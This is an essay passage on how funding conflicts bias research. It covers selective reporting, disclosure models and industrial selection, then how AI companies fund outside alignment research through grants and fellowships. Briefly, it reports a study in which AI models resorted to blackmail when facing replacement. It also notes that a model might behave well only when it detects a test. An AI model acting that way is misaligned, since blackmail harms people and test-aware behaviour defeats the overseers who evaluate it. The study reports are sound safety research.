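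In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, the philosopher Kevin Elliott (2013) argues that Conrad and Becker's ten criteria for research credibility are mostly indirect signs of quality, just as funding is. One criterion is whether a laboratory followed official rules of good practice. Those rules help to ensure that it kept to its stated design and recorded its data accurately, but researchers can still choose a strain of animal or a dose that makes harm harder to find. Elliott thinks there is better evidence for funding as a warning sign than for most of the ten criteria. He cites a comparison of studies of four industrial chemicals, in which 6 of 43 industry-funded studies found evidence of harm, compared with 71 of 118 others. He thinks scientists should correct for their own biases, as they do for instruments that read too high.

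The history of experiments gives some support to both sides. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, trace randomisation to disputes between people who didn't trust each other. In a 1662 text, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont proposed a contest to doctors who bled their patients. They would divide several hundred sick people by lot, count the funerals on each side, and bet 300 florins on the result. In the 1940s, British researchers put treatment assignments in sealed envelopes so that the doctors admitting patients could not steer the healthier ones towards a drug. Researchers who design trials have therefore long taken account of what the experimenter wants, but they responded by changing the experiment, which is close to what Conrad and Becker recommend.

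### What a report is evidence of

Bayes' rule tells a reader to update on everything she has learned. She has learned that a particular source reported a particular result, so the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × (probability that this source reports this if the new treatment is better ÷ probability that it reports this if the new treatment is worse)

This gives the same answer as before if the source reports everything it finds, but the answer can be very different if the source chooses what to report.

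Suppose a company sells the old treatment, and the new treatment's true cure rate is either 55% or 45%. A ten-patient study goes against the new treatment if four or fewer patients recover, which happens 26.2% of the time if the rate is 55% and 50.4% of the time if it is 45%. Hearing that one honest study went against the new treatment therefore multiplies the odds that its cure rate is 55% by 0.262 ÷ 0.504, or about 0.52.

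Now suppose the company ran ten such studies and would tell the public if any of them went against the new treatment. The chance that at least one did is 95.2% if the new treatment is better and 99.9% if it is worse, so hearing of one multiplies the odds that it is better by only 0.95. If the company says nothing, none of the ten studies went against the new treatment. The chance of that is 4.8% if the new treatment is better and 0.09% if it is worse, so the company's silence multiplies the odds by about 54. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of studies, for a reader who starts with a credence of 0.25 and knows how many the company ran.

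| Studies the company ran | Odds multiplied by, if it reports an unfavourable study | Credence afterwards | Odds multiplied by, if it reports nothing | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 54 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 0.25 | about 2,900 | 0.999 |

A company can also publish every study that suits it and withhold the rest. Suppose it runs ten studies and publishes three. A reader who takes the three at face value multiplies her odds by 0.52 for each, and her credence drops from 0.25 to 0.04. But each study she knows the company withheld must have had at least five recoveries, which multiplies her odds by 0.738 ÷ 0.496, or 1.49. Together, the three published and seven withheld studies multiply her odds by 2.3, so her credence should rise to 0.43. It rises even though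 the published studies are all unfavorable to the new treatment, because a bad treatment would have produced about five such studies out of ten.

She did not need to discount the three published studies. They were honest, and each counts for as much as an independent study would. Her first calculation was wrong because it left out the other seven. A regulator that has the complete list of studies and can check the methods learns nothing more from knowing who paid, so in that case Conrad and Becker are right. Most readers have no such list. For them, knowing who paid is evidence of what might be missing, so Elliott's advice is better.

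A reader can sometimes detect selective reporting without knowing who paid for the research. Suppose a source publishes ten studies of ten patients each, and all ten go against the new treatment. Without selective reporting, the chance of this is about one in 940 if the treatment is worse and one in 670,000 if it is better. The source is probably leaving something out, whether the treatment is better or worse.

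### When silence gives a company away

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that a sceptical audience can force an interested party to reveal what it knows. His argument applies to someone who can withhold information but can't lie, such as a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it.

Suppose quality has five equally likely grades, from 1 to 5. If buyers assume that a silent seller has the average grade of 3, sellers with grades 4 and 5 will prove their quality. Buyers then realise that a silent seller has a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a grade of 3 prove their quality too. That lowers the average for silent sellers to 1.5, and sellers with a grade of 2 do the same. Only sellers with a grade of 1 gain nothing by proving their quality, so buyers can infer that any silent seller has that grade.

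If this argument applied to research, nobody would need to force companies to publish. The silent company in the table is in the same position as the silent seller, and a reader who knows it ran ten studies learns almost as much from its silence as from the studies.

But the argument requires the audience to know that the company has something to reveal. Even a small doubt about this makes silence much weaker evidence, because a company that says nothing may have run no studies. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the company ran ten studies and thinks there is a 10% chance that it ran none, whichever treatment is better. If the new treatment is better, the chance of silence is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.048, or 0.143. If it is worse, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0009, or 0.101. Silence then multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by 1.4, compared with 54 if she were certain the studies existed.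 If she were 50% sure, the factor would be 1.05, and if she were 99% sure, it would be 5.3.

Uncertainty about how many studies there were also protects a company that does report something. A reader who hears of one unfavourable study should multiply her odds by 0.52 if it was the only study and by 0.95 if it was one of ten. Milgrom's argument also needs an audience that draws the right conclusion when results go unreported, which the simulated policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model never do.

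### A sceptical evaluator

Economists have studied an audience that does reason about selection. In the model by Di Tillio and colleagues, a researcher wants an evaluator, such as a drug regulator, to approve a treatment. The evaluator knows that the researcher has private information and could use it to bias the trial. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) simplified one version of the model and tested it in a laboratory.

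A treatment has an independent 50% chance of working in each of two places. Its average effect is 1 if it works in both, 0.5 if it works in one and 0 if it works in neither. The researcher can run a trial in only one place, and the trial shows whether the treatment works there. The evaluator sees the result without knowing how the researcher chose the place. If she approves the treatment, she gains its average effect minus some amount, such as the benefit of an existing treatment it would replace. If she refuses, she gains nothing.

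If the researcher picks a place at random, the expected average effect is 0.75 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. Now suppose he secretly learns whether the treatment works in one of the places. If it does, he runs the trial there, and if it doesn't, he runs it in the other. He then reports a success unless the treatment fails in both places, which raises his success rate from 50% to 75%. A success now leaves three equally likely possibilities, so the expected average effect is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. A failure proves that the treatment works in neither place.

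Selection has therefore made good news slightly weaker evidence and bad news conclusive. The table shows how this affects each side if the evaluator reasons perfectly.

| Cost of approval | Evaluator's average gain, random place | Evaluator's average gain, chosen place | Chance of approval, random place | Chance of approval, chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.20 | 50% | 75% |
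| 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The evaluator does better with a manipulated trial when the cost is below 0.5. At a cost of 0.2, she would approve the treatment even after a failure in a random place, so an honest trial can't change her decision, while a failure in a place the researcher chose stops her from approving a useless treatment. Between 0.5 and 0.75, she needs strong evidence to approve, and a success is weaker evidence when the researcher chose the place. At 0.7, a success no longer persuades her, so the researcher loses his chance of approval because he is able to cheat. Both would be better off if he could prove that he had chosen the place at random.

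Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a researcher who knows how healthy the subjects are and puts the healthier ones in the treatment group. A demanding evaluator who knows about this can gain from it. Suppose a very good outcome requires both a healthy subject and a treatment that works, and each subject has a 50% chance of being healthy. A working treatment then produces that outcome half the time in a random subject, but 75% of the time if the researcher treats the healthier of two. A useless treatment never produces it. Selective reporting, which is closest to what the propagandist does, instead harms a demanding evaluator.

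In Degan and colleagues' experiment, people played the two roles. The researchers mostly picked the place that the theory predicts. The evaluators departed from the theory significantly, although their decisions mostly shifted in the predicted direction when the cost changed. As predicted, selection helped evaluators when the cost was low or intermediate and hurt them when it was fairly high. The researchers always gained from being able to select, although the theory predicts that evaluators' scepticism will sometimes leave them worse off. This suggests that the evaluators did not discount the evidence enough, even though they knew that the researcher could select and had an interest in doing so.

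They were also in an easier position than most readers, because they knew exactly how much the researcher could have found out before the trial. A real evaluator seldom knows how many places a company looked at. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a company that ran 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme across the United States, with over 8 million people in total. Degan and colleagues report that results from the first ten sites significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101. A reader who had only the first ten results could not have worked out the correction.

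### How much readers discount

Readers trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how far they believed various research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest and asked again. Trust fell by 28% on average. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found a 31% drop among hospital clinicians who read about a fictional antidepressant study whose lead investigator had several conflicts.

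Barrios and colleagues argue that 28% understates the discount, because readers suspect that some papers have a conflict before anyone tells them. They estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39% less than the same paper without the conflict. A simplified calculation shows how both figures can be correct. About 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, had a potential conflict. If a paper without a conflict is worth 1 and a conflicted one 0.61, a paper whose status is unknown is worth the weighted average, 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.85. Learning that it has a conflict lowers its value from 0.85 to 0.61, a fall of 28%.

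Readers cared more about a sponsor's control over the results than about the size of a payment. Trust dropped by 37% when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. It dropped by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company supplied the data and waived that right. This is sensible, because a sponsor that can review the results can influence which ones appear, even if it pays little.

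Still, a fixed discount is the wrong kind of correction for selective publication. In the case of the company that published three of its ten studies, a reader who treated each published study as if it had 39% fewer net failures would lower her credence from 0.25 to 0.09. That is better than the 0.04 she would reach by trusting the studies completely, but her credence should have risen to 0.43, and no percentage discount on the published studies could have raised it. In other cases 39% is too much, for example when a company ran one study and had promised in advance to publish it.

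Barrios and colleagues measured how people react to interested sources, not how they should react. They compared the survey with studies of actual bias and found the results broadly in line. But factors other than the evidence also influenced respondents' judgments. Compared with financial economists, industrial-organisation economists were more forgiving of an expert witness writing about antitrust, their own field, and harsher on a consultant writing about a trading strategy. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers more readily admit bias in others than in close colleagues.

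### The cost to honest researchers

A reader who can't tell honest companies from selective ones has to treat their studies alike. Suppose half of all companies run one study and publish it whatever it finds, while the other half run ten and report an unfavourable one if they have it. An unfavourable study should then multiply the reader's odds by 0.81. If the reader knew the company was honest, the multiplier would be 0.52. An honest company's study therefore moves readers only about a third as far as it should on a log scale, while a selective company's study moves them too far.

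That reasoning is accurate given what the reader knows, but it is unfair to the honest company and gives it little reason to stay honest. Independent researchers lose some trust too. Only 2% of the economists Barrios and colleagues surveyed thought their profession disclosed its conflicts properly, so readers have some doubts even about papers that declare none. In the simplified calculation above, a paper with no conflict gets 85% of the trust it deserves.

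Elliott tries to limit the harm to honest researchers by discounting findings only when three conditions all hold: the findings are ambiguous or hard to establish, someone has a strong incentive to distort them, and that party has the opportunity to do so. A company testing whether its product works has little incentive to fool itself if a failure would be obvious to customers. Elliott found all three conditions in nearly every high-profile case, from smoking to industrial chemicals. He also warns that research can meet all three and still be excellent, so his conditions protect some honest researchers but not all.

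An honest company can also avoid the discount by giving up the power to select which results are shared, as the company that waived its right of review did. Whether it can prove it has done so depends on rules and institutions it does not control.

### Learning whom to trust

A reader could also judge sources by their record, regardless of who funds them. Holman and Bruner modelled this among scientists in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015). They added one biased member who never changes his mind to Zollman's network of honest scientists, and concluded that he prevents the community from ever converging on the truth.

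A simple example suggests why one biased scientist can do so much harm. If three honest scientists each run a ten-patient study every round on a new treatment that cures 55% of patients, together they average three more successes than failures per round. A biased colleague whose ten-patient studies show a cure rate of 35% averages three more failures than successes, which cancels out their results. An honest scientist who lost faith in the treatment would stop testing it, but the biased one never stops.

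In one of two remedies Holman and Bruner explored, scientists decide for themselves whom to trust, so the network changes as they learn about each other. They have to spot a biased colleague from his results, which is hard when studies are small. Even if the true cure rate were 45%, an honest ten-patient study would show three or fewer cures 27% of the time. But with 1,000 patients, 350 cures would be more than six standard deviations below the 450 expected, so a colleague who reported that result would stand out.

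Discounting evidence from an interested source is risky because scientists judge how believable a colleague's results are partly by what they already believe. Suppose a source reports that a new treatment fails. Readers initially think the source is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, or biased, meaning it always reports failure. A reader who was 90% confident that the treatment works should now put the chance that the source is reliable at only 15%, while a reader who was 10% confident should put it at 45%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they now disagree about how much to trust the source as well as about the treatment.

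O'Connor and Weatherall showed in a 2018 simulation how this kind of distrust can permanently split a community. All their scientists are honest and share everything, but each gives less weight to a colleague's results the further apart their credences are. The weight reaches zero when the gap multiplied by a mistrust factor reaches 1. If the factor is 2, a scientist ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 0.5 or more. Suppose most of the community becomes almost certain that the new treatment is better, while a few doubters remain below 0.49. The doubters ignore the majority's results, and because they prefer the old treatment they never test the new one themselves, so nothing in the model can change their minds, although good evidence is available to everyone. Communities polarised more often when the mistrust factor was higher.

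This is a serious objection to distrusting people because they disagree, but a weaker one to discounting studies because of who funded them. If two readers with opposite views apply the same rule to every sponsored study, they still draw on the same evidence, and their beliefs can still converge.

People may discount interested sources unevenly. Barrios and colleagues found that political conflicts lowered trust by 17% on average, but the figure varied a good deal depending on whether a Democrat was reading a Republican author or the reverse. If people notice a conflict of interest mainly when they dislike the conclusion, they end up discounting studies because they disagree with them. Readers can check for this by asking whether they would have discounted the study if the same funder had reported the opposite result. A result that hurts the funder deserves more trust than usual, since a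 selective funder would have been unlikely to publish it.

### Independent scientists who learned the favoured method

Industrial selection defeats discounting by funder in a different way, because the company's influence reaches researchers it never paid. Suppose there are 20 studies of a heart drug, all measuring whether it suppresses extra heartbeats, and the manufacturer funded eight. A reader who throws out those eight still has twelve independent studies that all make the drug look good. She may even decide that she was unfair to the eight, since the independent studies agree with them. In the 1980s, cardiologists without industry money would have given her the same reassurance.

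*What, Me Worry?* points out that some effects of industry appear only across a whole community, so they are hard to find by examining one researcher at a time. Conrad and Becker's approach works better here than discounting studies for their funding, because a reader who asked whether each study had measured the right thing would have doubted all 20, including the independent ones. But she would have had to question a measure that the regulator and most experts accepted.

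Still, if she knows that a company with a stake in the answer has supported the leading users of a method, she has a reason to ask how the field came to prefer it and whether studies that use another method agree. This is a reason to doubt the method itself, so it applies to the twelve independent studies as much as to the eight sponsored ones. Very few studies of these drugs had counted deaths before CAST, so she would have had no better evidence to turn to. She would have ended up unsure whether the drugs saved lives, which was all the evidence justified at the time.

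## How AI companies fund outside safety research

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also fund, equip and hire many of the outside researchers who study whether those systems are safe. Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. When independent researchers agree with a company, it matters who trained them and who pays them now.

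### Who pays and who chooses

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs one of the largest funds for outside safety research, the Alignment Project. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first grants and reports that the fund had grown to £27 million after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of that. The institute received more than 800 applications and helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 won grants.

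OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money pays for more of the projects the fund had already vetted and does not influence how the fund selects them. The timetable supports this, since applications closed in September 2025 and the institute planned to decide in November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. The average project received about £450,000, so OpenAI's share would cover about twelve projects, which would be the next on the list if the reviewers had already ranked the proposals.

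OpenAI's assurance does not cover companies that joined earlier, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were already backers when applications opened. Under the first-round rules in UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria" and set its own grant terms. It is unknown whether Anthropic or Amazon Web Services used that right.

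Companies can also affect which questions applicants think to ask. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in the research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The fund's expert advisers are mostly academics, but they include a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind and the head of Redwood. One of the academics, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants, so the company advisers are not the only ones whose organizations have an interest in the fund. The grants cover a wide range of work. LawZero is designing a system with a checking component that has as little ability as possible to act on its own, and a group of economists is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Neither project looks like one that a company chose to make its product look good.

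The British government expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year. The institute still expects to run other academic grants.

Companies are less directly involved in choosing who receives grants from one smaller fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, managed it at first.

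The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company, could soon spend far more than either fund. Its chair, Taylor, writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in medicine, jobs, communities and what it calls AI resilience. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a *New York Times* report that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments in eight months, after giving away about $41 million in 2025.

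Only part of this money goes to safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants, spread across biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. The foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for the programme's first specialist grantmaker in model safety.

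The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, whose products its grantees may examine. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value at the end of 2025. A 1% fall in that value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, or 13 times the resilience grants that Zaremba announced. If the foundation funds a study that finds OpenAI's models dangerous, the study could therefore reduce the foundation's assets. There is no public evidence that its grantmakers think about the share price, and its stated mission is to benefit humanity.

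Funders with nothing to sell have leanings too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its founders sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, mostly for research on controlling AI systems that may be working against their users. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment in the calendar year before the article appeared. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was also its own main funder.

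A charity that already believes AI is dangerous may favour researchers who agree. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, defends its role by arguing that governments move slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. TNW points out that the budget for scrutinising AI would then shrink whenever AI companies lost value.

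Governments also have an interest in the results of this research. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Britain's AI minister called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". A government that hopes AI will bring economic growth has some reason to prefer reassuring findings, although it would also have to deal with the consequences of an accident.

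### Fellowships, computing and jobs

In a fellowship, the company usually chooses the person and has a say in the project. Anthropic planned its first programme in 2024 for 10 to 15 people, and says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic researchers pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with a mentor.

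OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship in April, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output. The company says it is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. Its priority areas include testing models for safety and overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

Google's programmes are less clearly about safety. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes student researchers and fellows who join teams at Google and Google DeepMind for several months, sometimes to work on safety.

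Other organisations run similar schemes, with mentors from the same companies. MATS, a nonprofit, has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, among others. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, provides workspace for OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellows and runs its own programme, the Astra Fellowship. The table shows what three of the schemes pay.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Budget for computing |
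|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month | about $15,000 a month |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $15,000 a month |
| MATS | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $8,000 a month |

At these rates, an Anthropic fellow costs about $127,000, and 200 fellows would cost about $25 million. One company's fellowship is therefore comparable in size to the Alignment Project, a £27 million (about $36 million) fund with more than a dozen backers. The $25 million estimate may be too high if earlier fellows received less.

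Computing makes up nearly half the cost of an Anthropic fellow. Unlike a salary, money for computing determines which experiments are possible. Credits for a company's own models restrict the choice further. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose 14 projects on AI and society from more than 400 proposals and offered them $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Researchers can spend the cash on interviews or a rival's model, but the credits only on OpenAI's models.

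Access to the models matters at least as much. OpenAI argues that outsiders often find it difficult to do research on the most capable models, and that independent researchers are better placed to explore new and theoretical ideas. This division of labour is reasonable, but OpenAI causes part of the difficulty, since it decides who gets access. Its fellows receive credits but cannot use its internal systems. Anthropic likewise told applicants for its 2026 fellowships that they would mainly use publicly available models and services. Both companies have to protect their secrets and their users' privacy, but the outsiders they fund mostly study models that customers can already use, while a few chosen evaluators get more access.

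Jobs may be the strongest incentive. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time, which is about 70 people if the figure covers all 200. It also tells applicants that a good candidate would be interested in working there. Fellows who hope for an offer have a reason to avoid embarrassing the people who decide whether to make one, though a company that wants good safety researchers might prefer someone who finds serious faults. Many fellows might never have worked on AI safety without the programme, and Anthropic says the programme has helped many others get safety jobs elsewhere.

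### Does the model of industrial selection fit?

Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection has three conditions: scientists use different methods, the most productive scientists train more of the newcomers, and the company pays scientists whose methods suit it.

AI safety researchers use different methods. Some look for mathematical guarantees, some test how models behave, some study the computations inside them, and others design controls meant to hold even if a model tries to do harm. But the simulation requires methods that give different answers to the same question, as counting suppressed heartbeats and counting deaths did. AI safety plausibly has such methods. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a behavioural test, while a researcher who demands a proof of safety would probably pass no current model. Nobody has measured how strongly each method tends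 toward one answer, so this condition is only partly documented.

There is better evidence that output helps researchers advance. The Alignment Project judges applicants partly on their track record, and the fellowships aim for fellows to publish. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the programme, and more than a third have gone on to jobs at the company. Anthropic says it cares more about ability than credentials, so a beginner without papers can still get in. Methods can spread more directly through fellowships than in the simulation, because the company's own researchers train the fellows. Former fellows' agreement with Anthropic about how to test a model is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from researchers who learned their methods elsewhere.

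The companies select research by subject and type of work. OpenAI prefers empirical research, and Anthropic asks for empirical projects that match its priorities. There is no public evidence that either company chooses people because their methods make its models look good, and empirical work can produce unflattering results. Anthropic's fellows, for example, tested 16 leading models in simulated workplaces and found that models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

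A company could unintentionally favor certain conclusions by renewing grants or offering jobs to people whose results it found useful. To check, an investigator would need to see the rejected proposals and compare the later careers of funded and rejected applicants. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants. Those 41 would make a good comparison group because they passed the same first screening as the winners.

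Many newcomers to safety research work in the same buildings in Berkeley or with mentors from the same few companies. If the problems they study are hard and the studies are small, the Zollman effect could make them agree too soon, even if no funder favoured any conclusion.

### Which conclusion a company would want

Cigarette companies wanted people to believe that smoking was safe. It is harder to say what AI companies want people to believe about AI, because at least three conclusions could help them.

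An AI company that funds outside safety research could gain from a finding that its models are safe, which would help it sell them and avoid lawsuits. It could also gain from a finding that its preferred safety methods are good enough. OpenAI, for example, says that releasing gradually stronger models, with stronger safeguards each time, reveals problems early, and research that supported this would also support its business plan. A company could also gain from the view that AI is very dangerous and that responsible, well-funded developers should therefore lead. That view might attract investors and bring in rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, though it would be less useful to a company whose business depends on giving its models away.

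A company can say without contradiction that its present models are safe, that future ones could be catastrophic, and that its methods are the best way to prevent that catastrophe. Many people at these companies probably believe all three claims, and they may be right.

If a funder supports reassuring and alarming research alike, its biases may cancel out in the average, but the field still changes. Suppose 27% of scientists use methods that make AI look safer than it is, another 27% use methods that make it look equally too dangerous, and the remaining 46% use accurate ones. Each runs 75 trials a round. A funder that could give everyone in one group 100 extra trials divides the money between the two biased groups instead. Each scientist in them gets 50 extra trials, and the shares of all trials become

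27 × 125 : 27 × 125 : 46 × 75, or about 33% : 33% : 34%

The average result is still correct, but the accurate methods now produce 34% of the evidence instead of 46%, and fewer newcomers learn them. In Holman and Bruner's model, one scientist's method eventually takes over, so this funding makes it more likely that the surviving method is biased in one direction or the other.

Mixed aims also make it harder to judge a result by asking whether it hurts the funder. A report that AI models resort to blackmail looks like an admission, which would deserve extra trust, but it also supports the view that AI is dangerous and needs careful companies, so the funder may have been willing to see it published. The result that would hurt a company under any mixture of these aims is that AI is very dangerous and that the company's own methods cannot make it safe enough to continue. Company-funded research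 that reached this conclusion would be good evidence that the funder was not selecting for favourable answers. OpenAI has said it wants to support work that would matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale, which is at least compatible with publishing such a result.

The OpenAI Foundation's emphasis on resilience could have a subtler effect. Zaremba compares AI to fire and electricity, which societies made safer with building codes, breakers and independent testing, and writes that solving alignment is "only one part of the puzzle". If the public comes to think of AI safety mainly as air filters and secure networks, it may ask less about how companies build the models. Sugar companies' research on a vaccine against tooth decay worked in a similar way. Better protection against engineered diseases and cyberattacks would still be valuable whoever built the AI, and the foundation also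 funds research on the models.

### The charge of grantwashing

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, scientists who study AI and developmental psychology, called this "grantwashing", their term for giving researchers too little money and information for their work to be effective. They noted that the offer came a week after OpenAI's lawyers had denied that the company was to blame for the suicide of a California teenager who had used ChatGPT.

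Their first complaint is that the grants are small. OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project, while the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, so the whole $2 million would pay for about three grants of that size.

The size of a grant limits how many people a study can include. Suppose a study costs $500 per participant, and heavy use of a chatbot raises the rate of some symptom from 10% to 15%. A $100,000 grant would pay for 100 heavy users and 100 other people, while a $642,918 grant would pay for about 640 of each.

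| Grant | Chance of detecting the harm | Chance that heavy users appear to have fewer symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | about 19% | about 14% |
| $642,918 | about 78% | about 0.3% |

The small study will usually be inconclusive, and about one time in seven its result will be in the wrong direction. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist depended on such studies, and a company that wanted to prolong uncertainty could use them too, without influencing any researcher. If all the small studies were published, a reviewer could pool them, but twenty studies with different questions and groups of people would be hard to combine.

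Matias and Epps go too far when they say that underfunded studies inevitably give inconclusive results. A small grant can pay for interviews, a dataset or a pilot that helps someone else win a larger grant. Their complaint about grant size also applies poorly to the Alignment Project, whose average grant of £450,000 (about $600,000) is close to the median federal grant.

Matias and Epps's complaint that OpenAI kept its data from researchers is harder to answer. The company has records of how people use ChatGPT and, according to Matias and Epps, has developed ways to identify users who may be in distress. Researchers could learn more with those records than with a larger grant. Privacy is a real obstacle, but Matias and Epps argue that a well-designed access programme could protect vulnerable users.

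They also report that, in their own research, grieving families who blamed technology companies refused to speak to any scientist who took those companies' money. Courts and legislators may later question a funded scientist's testimony. An honest researcher who accepts a $5,000 grant could therefore lose access to the people she most needs to interview.

The best argument for the grants is that they quickly fund work that might not otherwise happen. In November 2026 OpenAI committed another $2 million, to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms protect against the company suppressing results, but they do not make the studies larger or give the teams OpenAI's records.

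Matias and Epps want AI companies to spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety science. They take the idea from the scholar Alondra Nelson and the figure from the Human Genome Project, which set aside that share for ethical, legal and social questions. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would be 3–5% of a research budget of only $150 million to $250 million. With the foundation's $130 million in resilience grants included, the total would be 3–5% of a budget of about $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion. But much of the grant money is for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and an OpenAI co-founder directs it.

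## What AI companies publish about safety and what they hold back

AI companies pay outsiders to study safety, but they also study it themselves and decide how much of their own research to share. A university can test soda without the manufacturer's permission because anyone can buy a bottle, but outsiders need an AI company's permission to test a model before its release or to see how people use it afterwards.

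*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor and two colleagues, describes how technology companies can use this position without committing fraud. Most of its examples come from social media, especially Meta, which also develops AI models.

### What a company controls

Technology companies record what their users do as part of their ordinary business, so they may notice early if a product does harm, while most other companies have to set up a study to find out. Scientists at technology companies usually work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

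Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They also said Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right about the lawyers' advice, later investigators could not recover the missing studies, because researchers never did them.

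The same article cites the case of Timnit Gebru, who left Google after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues say Google fired her, while Google said she resigned.

Outsiders who get data have to trust the company that supplies it. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. After publishing several papers, they discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to check theirs against.

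In 2020, Meta and a group of academics studied how Facebook and Instagram affected the American election. They registered their plans in advance, which should make it harder to hide unwelcome results. But during the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the papers' peer reviewers did not know about them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Even if the registered analysis was sound, its results could apply only to the platform as it was during those few months.

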